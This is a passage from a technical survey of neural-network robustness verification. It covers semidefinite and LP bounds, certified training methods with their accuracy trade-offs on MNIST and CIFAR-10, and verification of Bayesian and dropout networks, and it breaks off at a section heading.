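Both scores from the SDP-FO paper fall between the two earlier ones, as we would expect if the paper solved the final LP exactly but used intermediate bounds that take less compute. The paper does not state which bounds it used, and the smaller sample of 500 images could explain part of the difference. Even the tightest LP verifies less than half as many images on MLP-Adv-B as SDP-FO does, so the choice of bounds does not change the main conclusion.

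Different intermediate bounds could also explain why the LP verified 0% on PGD-NN in 2018 but 26.6% in 2020. Raghunathan and colleagues computed the 2018 bounds with interval arithmetic.

They cannot explain the doubtful 2018 figure of 3% for Grad-NN. The 39.5% from 2020 has some independent support, because Salman and colleagues report 39.9% for a network with the same layer sizes. That network may be Grad-NN itself, since its score from an exact verifier, 69.2%, matches the one listed for Grad-NN in 2020.

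The 2020 paper's comparison with exact verification mistakenly overstates SDP-FO's advantage. For MLP-Adv-B, the paper lists a verified accuracy of 34.4% for a mixed-integer solver, a complete method that had up to an hour per problem. In the original table, 34.37% is the share of images that the solver failed to verify, so its verified accuracy was 65.6%. SDP-FO's 79.2% is still higher, but by about 14 points instead of 45.

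### Verifying an image generator

The solver also accepts quadratic specifications, which Dathathri and colleagues tested on a variational autoencoder. The encoder network in such a model turns an image into a latent code, a short list of numbers that each have a mean and a standard deviation, and the decoder network turns a code back into an image. The researchers were interested in these models because other work had used them to describe changes that are hard to write as a formula, such as a change in lighting. A specification about lighting then includes a neural network that was not trained for verification.

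The test asked whether small changes to the code could spoil the reconstruction of an MNIST digit s:

‖s − decoder(z)‖² ≤ 40.97

The requirement covers every code z in which each number is within α standard deviations of its mean. The left side is the sum of the squared pixel errors. The threshold is the median squared distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit with a different label. It is fairly generous, allowing a typical error of about 0.23 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

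The decoder had about 10,000 activations, and the test used 100 digits. Up to α = 0.1, SDP-FO verified nearly as many digits as survived a PGD attack. It still verified about half the digits at α = 0.5, while interval arithmetic was already down to half at about α = 0.01, a radius 50 times smaller.

Interval arithmetic is a weak baseline because it bounds each pixel separately and adds up the worst errors, even if no single code can produce them all. The LP was left out of the comparison because it cannot handle a quadratic objective without a further relaxation, such as the one Qin and colleagues had used for the pendulum. The close match with the attack is stronger evidence that the bounds were tight than the comparison with interval arithmetic. Each problem took up to seven hours, including about two for the final eigendecomposition.

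### Why less memory did not remove the size limit

Dathathri and colleagues found that SDP-FO's bounds became loose as networks grew, although its search can in principle run on very large networks. The share of images that neither the attack nor the verifier could settle was 13.4% for CNN-A-Mix and 31.2% for CNN-B-Adv, which has twice as many activations. For the versions trained with a larger radius, it was 7.8% and 16.0%. The networks in each pair were also trained differently, but the researchers report that the gap widened further with network size in preliminary experiments.

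The cause could be the relaxation or the search. On PGD-NN the search was nearly optimal, but nobody could run an interior-point solver on the convolutional networks to check whether the same was true there. The researchers concluded that further scaling would need a better formulation or optimiser.

Chiu and Zhang (2022) later saved memory in another way in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*. Any matrix of the form P = YYᵀ is positive semidefinite, so their solver searches over a matrix Y with one row per neuron and only a few columns. This search is no longer convex and may stop at a local maximum below the SDP's true maximum, so the result is not a valid bound until a further check confirms that it is the global maximum. SDP-FO avoids this problem because every choice of its multipliers gives a valid bound.

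*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) applied the low-rank approach to the tighter relaxation that also requires products of non-negative quantities to be non-negative. In tests on 100 ReLU networks, its bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, and the running time grew linearly with network size. The extra constraints make it harder to check that a solution is globally optimal, because many sets of multipliers fit the same solution and only some of them prove its optimality. The method therefore runs a second optimisation to look for a set that does.

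## Should networks be trained to be verifiable, or verified as they are?

SDP-FO verifies networks after training and can take hours on a single problem. Certified training instead adds a worst-case bound to the training loss, so that even a verifier that uses little compute can prove a lot about the finished network. It gives the highest verified accuracies on CIFAR-10, but it lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. In the strongest published results, clean accuracy falls by about 10 to 12 percentage points at a radius of 2/255 and by more than 35 at 8/255.

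### The arguments on each side

Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) argue in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* that a verifier is of limited use when a network violates its specification, because the result does not show how to change the network. Certified training changes the weights directly. It also allows verification with bounds that take little compute, and extends guarantees to larger radii. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, networks with certified training now reach a verified accuracy of about 94%, compared with 43.4% for an adversarially trained network verified with SDP-FO.

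The main argument against certified training is that it lowers accuracy. Dvijotham and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the extra loss term over-regularises networks, leaving them with sparse filters and unused capacity. A company with a network already in production would also have to retrain it, after choosing the specification and radius. Some specifications are learned networks, like the image decoder that SDP-FO verified. Retraining such a decoder to make it easier to verify could change the images it produces, and therefore what the specification means.

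However, a network with only standard training usually has little robustness to prove. When Gowal and colleagues attacked one on CIFAR-10 with PGD, it classified 12.8% of the images correctly under perturbations of up to 2/255 and none at 8/255. SDP-FO got its best results on networks with some form of robust training, mostly adversarial, which also reduces accuracy. In practice, the choice is between adversarial training followed by a very strong verifier and certified training followed by a weaker one.

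### Putting a bound into the loss

Let mᵢ be the lead of the correct label's score over the score of wrong label i. The usual training loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is then

log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

A robust network needs a low loss on the worst input in the norm ball. Adversarial training approximates this input with an attack, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound, computed by replacing the correct label's lead over each wrong label with a verifier's lower limit on that lead. The bound holds because a smaller lead always means a larger loss. With one wrong label, a lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.13. If the verifier can only prove that the lead stays above −1, the certified loss is 1.31, and training will raise the lower limit on the lead.

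Wong and Kolter computed the bounds in a single pass through their backward network. The pass uses ordinary network operations, so standard software can compute how the bounds change with each weight. Their convolutional MNIST network reached 94.2% verified accuracy at a radius of 0.1.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used a semidefinite bound for the same purpose when they trained Grad-NN. It limits how steeply the difference between two scores can change, and multiplying that limit by ε bounds the attacker's gain. The bound depends only on the weights, so the same one applies to every training image. The dual of the SDP reduces to an eigenvalue problem, which can be included in the training loss. But the method needs an SDP for every pair of classes, and the network can have only one hidden layer, which must be fully connected. Wong and Kolter put the method's verified accuracy on MNIST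 at 65%. Much of their lead over it came from using a larger, convolutional network. On the small networks that both methods could handle, Wong and Kolter's method had higher verified accuracy but lower clean accuracy.

### A second network that predicts the multipliers

The 2018 dual method was too slow for training because it ran a separate search for the multipliers for every image. In predictor-verifier training, Dvijotham and colleagues instead used a second network to predict the multipliers from the classifier's activations and the correct label. A poor prediction loosens the resulting bound, ζ, but does not invalidate it. This would not work with Wong and Kolter's dual, because its multipliers must satisfy equations that approximate predictions would usually violate.

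The two networks learn together by minimising

(1 − κ) · (classification loss) + κ · log(1 + ζ)

where κ sets the weight of the bound. (As printed, the logarithm is undefined once ζ falls to −1, so the formula probably should have exp(ζ) in place of ζ.) Each training step adjusts the second network to tighten the bound, and adjusts the classifier both to fit the labels and to lower the bound.

On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the resulting network had a verified accuracy of 95.6%. Training took about 20 minutes, compared with five hours for Wong and Kolter's method on a slightly slower GPU. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.03, clean accuracy was 48.6% and verified accuracy was 26.7%.

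The learned multipliers improved verified accuracy surprisingly little. A verifier that always outputs zero is equivalent to using interval bounds. With all the weight on the bound (κ = 1), it reached a verified accuracy of 95.0% on MNIST, compared with 95.6% for the best learned version, and 27.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2%. The difference was larger, 4.4 points, on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

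### Training with interval bounds

Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues dropped the second network and trained on interval bounds alone. Their loss is

κ · (loss on the real scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

The worst-case scores combine the lower limit for the correct label with the upper limits for all the others. Used naively, this loss makes training unstable, so the researchers introduced it gradually, starting with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then lowering κ to 1/2 and raising the radius to its final value. An ablation showed that the growing radius was necessary. The final training radius can exceed the test radius. On MNIST, the network that performed best at a test radius of 0.3 had been trained with a final radius of 0.4.

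They also tightened the bound by merging the last layer with the specification. Suppose the two-unit network had two scores, a₁ + a₂ and a₁. The first is never below the second, because their difference is a₂, which is never negative. But interval arithmetic puts the first in [0, 4] and the second in [0, 2], which would allow the first to fall 2 below the second. Bounding the difference directly avoids this error.

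Interval training is fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for standard training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for the faster 2018 version of Wong and Kolter's method. The table shows the accuracy of the trained networks. The mixed-integer solver is a complete verifier, run with a limit of ten minutes per image.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Verified by intervals alone | Verified by mixed-integer solver | Earlier best cited |
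|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.3% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.2% | 44.1% | 50.0% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.5% | 31.6% | 32.0% | 21.8% |

The earlier best for 8/255 leaves out the predictor-verifier network, which had verified 26.7% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.03.

In three of the four tests, interval arithmetic verified nearly as many images as the solver. Its bounds are very loose on most networks, but training had made them almost exact on these. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, interval arithmetic verified about six percentage points fewer images than the solver, and the training method also did worse than the earlier best, by Wong and colleagues.

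Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and labelled with 1,000 classes. At a radius of 1/255, its verified accuracy was 6.1%, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing. But its clean accuracy was only 16.0%, compared with 51.2% after standard training.

### Trading clean accuracy for provable accuracy

In 2019, Dvijotham and colleagues tested their faster semidefinite method on CIFAR-10 networks that lie between the two extremes. They trained each network on a mixture of the ordinary loss, the loss under a PGD attack and the interval loss, and varied the weight of the interval loss. The table shows results for the three medium-sized networks, each with 47,000 hidden units, at a radius of 2/255.

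| Interval weight | Clean accuracy | After PGD attack | Semidefinite method | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 70.7% | 53.3% | 34.6% | 28.7% |
| Middle | 73.7% | 56.9% | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| Lowest | 75.5% | 56.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |

Reducing the interval weight raised clean accuracy by 4.8 points and lowered verified accuracy by 20. The networks did not become easier to attack, so most of the drop in verified accuracy probably comes from looser bounds. For the network with the lowest interval weight, 42% of the images withstood the attack but could not be verified, even though the semidefinite method took about 1,000 seconds per image.

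The researchers reported that the semidefinite method's advantage over the LP shrinks as the interval weight grows. The relative advantage does shrink, from 64% more images verified at the lowest weight to 21% more at the highest, but the gap in percentage points hardly changes across these three networks (5.9, 5.5 and 5.7).

Two smaller networks do not fit the pattern. The one with higher clean accuracy (75.5% compared with 73.9%) was also far easier to verify (42.7% compared with 4.5%). Their order in the table also contradicts its caption, so the paper may contain an error here.

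### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Tighter bounds often give a worse training signal than looser ones, even though they are closer to the true worst-case loss. Jovanović and colleagues (2022) called this the paradox of certified training and examined why it happens. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that retrains the leading methods under equal conditions, summarises the explanation: losses based on tighter relaxations can be discontinuous and overly sensitive to small changes in the weights.

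The two-unit network shows how a jump can arise. CROWN's usual rule sets the slope α of a unit's lower line to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. Here u and −l are both 2, so the rule is exactly at its switching point. If training gives both units a tiny negative bias, α is 0 and the lower limit on the output is 0. With a tiny positive bias, α is 1 and the limit drops to about −2, the minimum of z₁ + z₂. The gradient carries no information about such a jump. The interval limit stays at 0 or very close to it in both cases.

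A second explanation is that interval training changes the network more. Mao and colleagues measure propagation tightness, the ratio of the width of the best possible output limits to the width of the interval limits. A value near 1 means that the interval bound is almost exact. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work showing that interval training raises this value and that methods without interval bounds do not.

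Tighter relaxations sometimes work better for training, although Melis and colleagues describe them as consistently worse. The benchmark compares pure interval training with CROWN-IBP, which adds CROWN's linear bounds in the final step. On CIFAR-10, interval training had the higher verified accuracy at 8/255 (35.3% against 32.6%), while CROWN-IBP had the higher at 2/255 (57.1% against 56.0%). CROWN-IBP also did better on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The difficulty seems to come from optimising the loss rather than from tightness itself. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites evidence that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, as well as attempts to make their losses smoother.

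### Training on a bound that isn't valid

Only the final verifier has to be sound. The training loss can therefore be any quantity that leads to a good network, even one that underestimates the worst case. MTL-IBP, which De Palma developed with Dvijotham, Bunel, Stanforth and others, uses

(1 − τ) · (loss under attack) + τ · (interval loss)

The 2019 experiment used nearly the same mixture, but its proofs had to come from the LP and the weakened semidefinite method. The newer work uses branch and bound, which can verify networks whose interval bounds are loose, so the interval weight can be much smaller. Melis and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet with a similar loss. As the weight fell, clean accuracy rose, while verified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

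Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the new network. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network learns to imitate the teacher's internal features. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the new network learns to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. Both methods also use interval bounds.

SortNet instead uses an architecture that guarantees no score can change by more than the largest change in any pixel. If the correct label's score leads by more than 2ε, changing each pixel by at most ε cannot change the prediction, so no further verification is needed.

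### How large is the accuracy cost now?

The seven-layer convolutional network used in most of this work reaches 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training. The table shows the results of training for robustness.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.2% | 1.2% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| Interval training (2018) | 70.2% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 32.0% |
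| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

The 2018 results come from a different architecture, as do SortNet's. The verified figures for adversarial training cover only 500 images, each given up to ten minutes of branch and bound.

Small differences between the recent methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. In one of De Palma's runs, 64.6% of images were verified at 2/255 for a network trained with CC-Dist, but the figure was 59.8% when Melis and colleagues retrained it with a different teacher. Mao and colleagues found that the reported advantages of newer methods often shrink when the older ones are tuned as carefully.

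At a perturbation radius of 2/255, AD-CERT loses 12 points of clean accuracy compared with standard training, and CC-Dist loses 10. At 8/255, even CC-Dist and SortNet lose about 36 points. Adversarial training loses only 3 points at the smaller radius and 13 at the larger, so most of the loss comes from making the network verifiable, not from making it robust. The drop is much smaller on MNIST, an easier task. At a radius of 0.3, AD-CERT verifies 94.0% of images and has a clean accuracy of 98.9%, compared with 99.5% for standard training.

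Since 2018, verified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 has risen by about 15 points over interval training, but the best ReLU networks have gained only about 4 points at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius. Mao and colleagues found that every certified training method they tested on CIFAR-10 switches off many neurons when the radius is large.

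A better verifier would barely raise the verified accuracy of the certified networks. AD-CERT's network at 8/255 withstands AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on 36.7% of images, and branch and bound already verifies 35.8%. The adversarially trained network withstands the same attacks on 41.6%, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about it. If most of those images are truly safe, a verifier that could prove it would give this network slightly higher verified accuracy than SortNet, and its clean accuracy is 23 points higher. This is the best remaining argument for verifying networks as they are. So far, no verifier has come close on networks of this size. SDP-FO verified 18.0% at 8/255, but on a smaller network.

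A third option, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds with high probability, and De Palma notes that it works best when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited. The method can handle ImageNet, where *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5.

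## How can a network be verified when its weights or inputs are random?

Apart from randomised smoothing, the methods described so far are for networks that always give the same output for the same input. Some networks are random by design, and sensor noise can make the inputs random too, so a useful specification has to concern averages or probabilities. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) extended the 2018 dual to such specifications by turning its multipliers into functions. The best functions give the exact worst case but are generally too hard to compute. Simpler ones gave much stronger guarantees than bound propagation, although those for convolutional networks were still weak.

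### Random networks and expected outputs

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The distribution is usually a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are learned in training. To make a prediction, the user draws many sets of weights, runs the network with each set and averages the resulting probabilities. If the predictions differ between sets, the average is less confident, which can indicate that the input is unlike the training data.

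Monte Carlo dropout has the same purpose. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Most users turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and averages the predictions from many random passes.

Berrada and colleagues write a probabilistic specification as

ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0 for every p₀ in P₀

Here p₀ is a distribution of inputs, P₀ is the set of input distributions to cover, φ(p₀) is the resulting distribution of outputs, and ψ turns that distribution into a number. They tested three kinds of specification:

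- For every input in a norm ball, the expected probability of the correct label is at least as high as that of any other label. (The formula in the paper has the two labels the wrong way round.)
- For every small perturbation of an unfamiliar image, the expected probability of each label stays below a threshold, so that a detector can tell that the network is unsure.
- The same limit on confidence holds when the image contains random noise whose distribution is only partly known.

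The expectation applies to the probabilities, not the scores, because users average the probabilities. An appendix gives further examples, such as requiring a network to become less certain as its input gets noisier.

### A multiplier for every possible value

In the 2018 dual, each multiplier belongs to an equation between numbers. In a random network, the equations link distributions. Let pₖ be the distribution of the activations at layer k, and let πₖ(y | x) be the probability that activations x at that layer lead to activations y at the next. Then, for every y,

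pₖ₊₁(y) = ∫ πₖ(y | x) pₖ(x) dx

Each possible y has its own equation and therefore its own multiplier, λₖ₊₁(y). Together, these multipliers form a function of the layer's activations, which Berrada and colleagues call a functional multiplier. Adding the equations to the objective and collecting the terms for each layer gives a bound with three parts:

- the maximum over p_K of ψ(p_K) − E[λ_K(x_K)], for the output layer K
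- for each layer k from 1 to K − 1, the maximum over xₖ of E[λₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ] − λₖ(xₖ)
- the maximum over p₀ in P₀ of E[λ₁(x₁)], for the input

The verifier can solve these problems separately. For the middle layers, it only has to search over single points instead of distributions, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that, by weak duality, this bound is valid for any choice of functions.

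The theorem also gives the best functions when ψ is an expected value, E[c(x_K)]:

λ_K(x) = c(x), and λₖ(x) = E[λₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x]

With this choice, λₖ(x) is the expected final result when layer k has activations x. The problems for the output and middle layers all have a maximum of zero, and the input problem becomes the original verification problem. The bound is therefore exact, but computing it is as hard as solving the original problem. Computing λ₁ at a single point requires averaging over all the random weights in the later layers, and maximising it requires finding the worst case of the whole network, which is NP-hard even without randomness.

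### Four multipliers for one random weight

Suppose that a weight w is 0 or 2 with equal chance, x lies between 0 and 1, and h = wx. We want the largest expected value of min(h, 1). When w is 0, the value is 0, and when w is 2, it is at most 1. The answer is therefore 1/2, which every x from 1/2 upwards attains. The functional bound is

max { min(h, 1) − λ(h) : 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 } + max { ½λ(0) + ½λ(2x) : 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 }

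| λ(h) | Output problem | Input problem | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3h/2 − h²/2 | 0 | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| min(h, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first row ignores the probabilities and assumes the worst weight. No linear multiplier can improve on its bound, because the expected value of θh is θx, which depends only on the average weight, 1, and a network whose weight was always 1 could reach an output of 1. A quadratic multiplier also uses the average of h², which lowers the bound to 9/16, the lowest that any quadratic multiplier can give. The function from Theorem 1 gives the exact answer.

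Two earlier methods are special cases of this framework. For a deterministic network with a linear specification, linear multipliers give the 2018 dual. Quadratic multipliers give the same optimal bound as the SDP relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues if each linear step is grouped with its ReLU and an SDP relaxation bounds each group's problem.

### What the verifier computes

For Bayesian and dropout networks, Berrada and colleagues used only linear multipliers. Each middle-layer problem then depends on the random weights only through their averages, and the verifier can solve it with the 2018 formulas. The spread of the weights still affects the intermediate bounds, which must hold for every set of weights the user could draw.

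The method needs bounded support, meaning that each layer's output must stay within finite limits. Dropout meets this condition because a unit is either on or off. Gaussian weights have no largest or smallest value, so for the Bayesian networks, the researchers cut off each Gaussian at three standard deviations from its mean.

The output layer needs a new algorithm to maximise a weighted sum of softmax probabilities minus a linear function of the scores, with each score between two limits. At the maximum, each score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or between them, so n classes give 3ⁿ combinations. For each combination, the roots of a polynomial give the candidate values for the scores between their limits. A cluster of processors can check the 59,049 combinations for ten classes in milliseconds, but 100 classes would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷, too many to enumerate. During the search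 for multipliers, gradient ascent replaces the exact algorithm, which runs only for the final bound.

### Results for Bayesian and dropout networks

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues trained the Bayesian networks on MNIST in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), without trying to make them easy to verify. The table shows verified accuracy on 500 test images for linear bound propagation and the functional Lagrangian, and the accuracy that remained after an attack.

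| Hidden layers | Hidden units in total | Radius | Bound propagation | Functional Lagrangian | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 74.8% |

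The improvement took more than 500 extra seconds per image, while bound propagation alone took about 17 seconds. On the largest network, the improvement was only 3 points, and about a third of the images remained undecided.

Intermediate bounds mattered as much here as they had for ordinary networks. With intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, the functional Lagrangian verified only 57.0% of images for the one-layer network with 512 units, less than linear bound propagation verified by itself. On this network, better intermediate bounds added 17.6 points and the functional Lagrangian added 14.4.

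For unfamiliar images, the researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network is more confident about a familiar image than about an unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50%. To calculate the guaranteed AUC, they replaced the network's confidence on each unfamiliar image with a verified upper limit. No verifier can guarantee a higher AUC than the one measured under an attack that tries to raise the network's confidence on unfamiliar images.

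The largest test used VGG-64, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout before its last layer. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which shows 100 other kinds of object. At a radius of 0.001, the functional Lagrangian raised the guaranteed AUC from 0% to 29.5%. The AUC under attack was 67.4%. The method added about 49 seconds to the 372 seconds that bound propagation took.

A guarantee of 29.5% is a large improvement on none, but it does not rule out a detector that does worse than guessing. The radius is also only about a quarter of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The network is smaller than the 11.8 million neurons listed in the paper, since the layer sizes in the appendix add up to about 92,000. The larger number is 128 times that, so it may count a whole batch of images.

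On a small Bayesian network that had to distinguish MNIST digits from other handwritten characters, the guaranteed AUC rose from 55.4% to 65.0% at a radius of 0.01 and from 18.9% to 36.1% at 0.05. The AUC under attack rose slightly as the radius grew, from 86.9% to 88.8%. Under a perfect attack, a larger radius could not raise the AUC, so the attack probably missed stronger perturbations, and the true worst-case AUC may be closer to the guarantee than these figures suggest.

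### Noise with an unknown distribution

The two-unit network from earlier sections shows how knowing something about the noise can help. Its output, a₁ + a₂, can reach 2 when x₁ and x₂ range freely over [−1, 1]. Suppose instead that both inputs are random noise in this range, and we know only that their means are zero. The output equals x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|), so its expected value is at most 1.

With the linear multiplier ½(z₁ + z₂), the input problem contributes zero because the noise averages to zero. Each unit contributes at most 1, so the bound is 2. The triangle relaxation, which does not use the probabilities, gives a bound of 3. Adding (√2/8)(z₁² + z₂²) to the multiplier lowers the bound from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

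Berrada and colleagues went beyond averages and squares by adding an exponential. They tested a convolutional MNIST network on unfamiliar images with noise in every pixel. The noise ω in each pixel had to lie between −0.04 and 0.04 and satisfy

E[exp(tω)] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every t, with σ = 0.1

This condition, called sub-Gaussian, means that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. To use it, the researchers gave the first layer a linear-exponential multiplier:

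λ₁(x) = α·x + exp(γ·x + κ)

If the noise in different pixels is independent, the expected value of the exponential is a product with one factor for each pixel, and the tail condition bounds every factor. For an image s and a first layer Ws + b, this gives

E[exp(γ·x₁ + κ)] ≤ exp(γ·(Ws + b) + κ + σ²‖Wᵀγ‖²/2)

(The published formula leaves out Ws.) Independent noise from many pixels tends to cancel. In a sum over 100 pixels, noise of up to 0.04 per pixel could add up to 4 in the worst case, but if the noise is independent, the standard deviation of the sum is at most 0.4.

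The guaranteed AUC was 5.4% for bound propagation, 5.6% for linear multipliers and 23.2% for the linear-exponential multiplier, which took an extra 761 seconds. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the exponential term. However, the tail condition added little information about the noise with the published settings. By Hoeffding's lemma, any noise between −0.04 and 0.04 with a mean of zero satisfies the condition with σ = 0.04. The researchers could have used this smaller σ without further assumptions, which would probably have tightened their bound.

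The guarantee also depends on the noise model, and Berrada and colleagues warn that an inaccurate one could make a system seem more reliable than it is. For example, if neighbouring pixels share the same disturbance, the noise does not cancel as the formula assumes.

### One sampled network or the average of many

In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues verified a different property of Bayesian networks. For a set of inputs T and a set of safe outputs S, they define probabilistic safety as

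P_safe = Prob over the weights w of { f(x; w) is in S for every x in T }

This is the chance that a single sampled network is safe on the whole input set. Berrada and colleagues instead asked whether the average prediction is correct at each input, since users of Bayesian networks normally act on the average.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose that the weights give three equally likely networks, which are fully confident at every input but misclassify separate parts of the norm ball. None of them is safe on the whole ball, so P_safe is 0, but at least two are right at every input, so the average prediction is always correct. Now suppose that there are two labels, and that 90% of the networks give the correct one a probability of 51% throughout the ball, while the rest give it 0% at one particular input. P_safe is 90%, but at that input the average probability of the correct label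 is about 46%, so the average prediction is wrong.

To bound P_safe from below, Wicker and colleagues draw a set of weights and place a box around it. They then use interval or linear bound propagation to check every network in the box on every input in T. If all are safe, the probability of the box counts towards the lower bound. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, they proved that P_safe was above 0.9 for more than half of 100 MNIST images.

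The boxes must be large to contain much probability. That network has about 270,000 weights, so even a box centred on their means must extend about five standard deviations in each direction to contain 90% of the probability. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) presents two algorithms that enlarge each box until the safety check fails. One uses the gradient to extend the box further in directions that do not risk violating the specification. Their lower bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were up to 40% tighter than those of the earlier method.

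Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) extended the box method to average predictions in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They take the lowest probability of the correct class in each box, weight it by the probability of the box, and assume that the correct class has zero probability for all weights outside the boxes. This method needs no cut-off for Gaussian weights. For one photograph of a speed-limit sign, they proved that the average probability of the correct class stayed above 0.8 within a radius of 2/255.

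### How much does the cut-off matter?

In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) object that cutting off the tails of the Gaussians leaves out most of the original distribution. A single weight lies within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 99.7%, but the chance that every weight does shrinks exponentially with the number of weights. They put this chance at 0.1% for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units. For the one-layer MNIST network with 512 units, it is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁸.

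The 2021 results are still meaningful, because the cut-off reduces each weight's standard deviation by only about 1%, and a user could run exactly the verified network by redrawing any weight outside the limits. But the proof does not carry over to the original Gaussian network. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) deliberately use a cut-off for safety. A controller with Gaussian weights usually has some chance of producing an unsafe action, so they compute a safe range for the weights and reject any draw outside it. This lets them guarantee safety for an unlimited time, although Batten and colleagues note that the method works only for small networks.

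BNN-DP covers the whole Gaussian distribution. It works backwards from the output, treating the expected final result as a function of each layer's activations. These functions are the best multipliers in Theorem 1, but BNN-DP only bounds each one above and below with piecewise linear functions. The upper functions are also valid multipliers, and by Theorem 1 they would give a bound at least as tight as BNN-DP's own. The weakness of the 2021 experiments therefore came from the choice of linear multipliers rather than from the framework.

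On MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, BNN-DP certified an average radius of 0.0131, compared with 0.0073 for the functional Lagrangian with a cut-off at three standard deviations. With three hidden layers of 64 units, the radii were 0.0032 and 0.0016. BNN-DP was much faster on these classification tasks. For Bayesian convolutional networks, the functional Lagrangian certified slightly larger radii, but only for the cut-off distribution.

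### Newer probabilistic verifiers

Several newer verifiers address a simpler problem, a fixed network whose inputs follow one known distribution. They divide the inputs into regions and try to prove each region safe or unsafe. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower bound on the chance of a safe output, and splitting the undecided regions tightens this bound. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and that ProbStar, a verifier that enumerates the linear pieces of a network, only handles ReLU networks. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the weighted sums inside the network instead of on the inputs.

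*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) extends certified training to variational autoencoders, which draw their latent codes at random, by reducing their training to certified training of ordinary networks.

A proof about an average does not exactly apply to the prediction a user sees, because the user averages only a finite number of draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 draws are enough to bring the average probability of one label at one input within 0.01 of its true value with 99% confidence. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) addresses this computational burden by adapting the number of draws, and it offers statistical guarantees instead of a proof that always holds.

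## How did splitting the problem between layers improve the dual bounds?

The 2018 dual can approach the LP bound, but its search is slow, and stopping early can leave a loose bound. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues at Oxford and DeepMind rearranged the problem to make the search more efficient, although the best possible bound is still the LP bound. A second group, from DeepMind and Google Research, sped up the same relaxation by searching over the network's values instead of multipliers.

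### Two copies of every weighted sum

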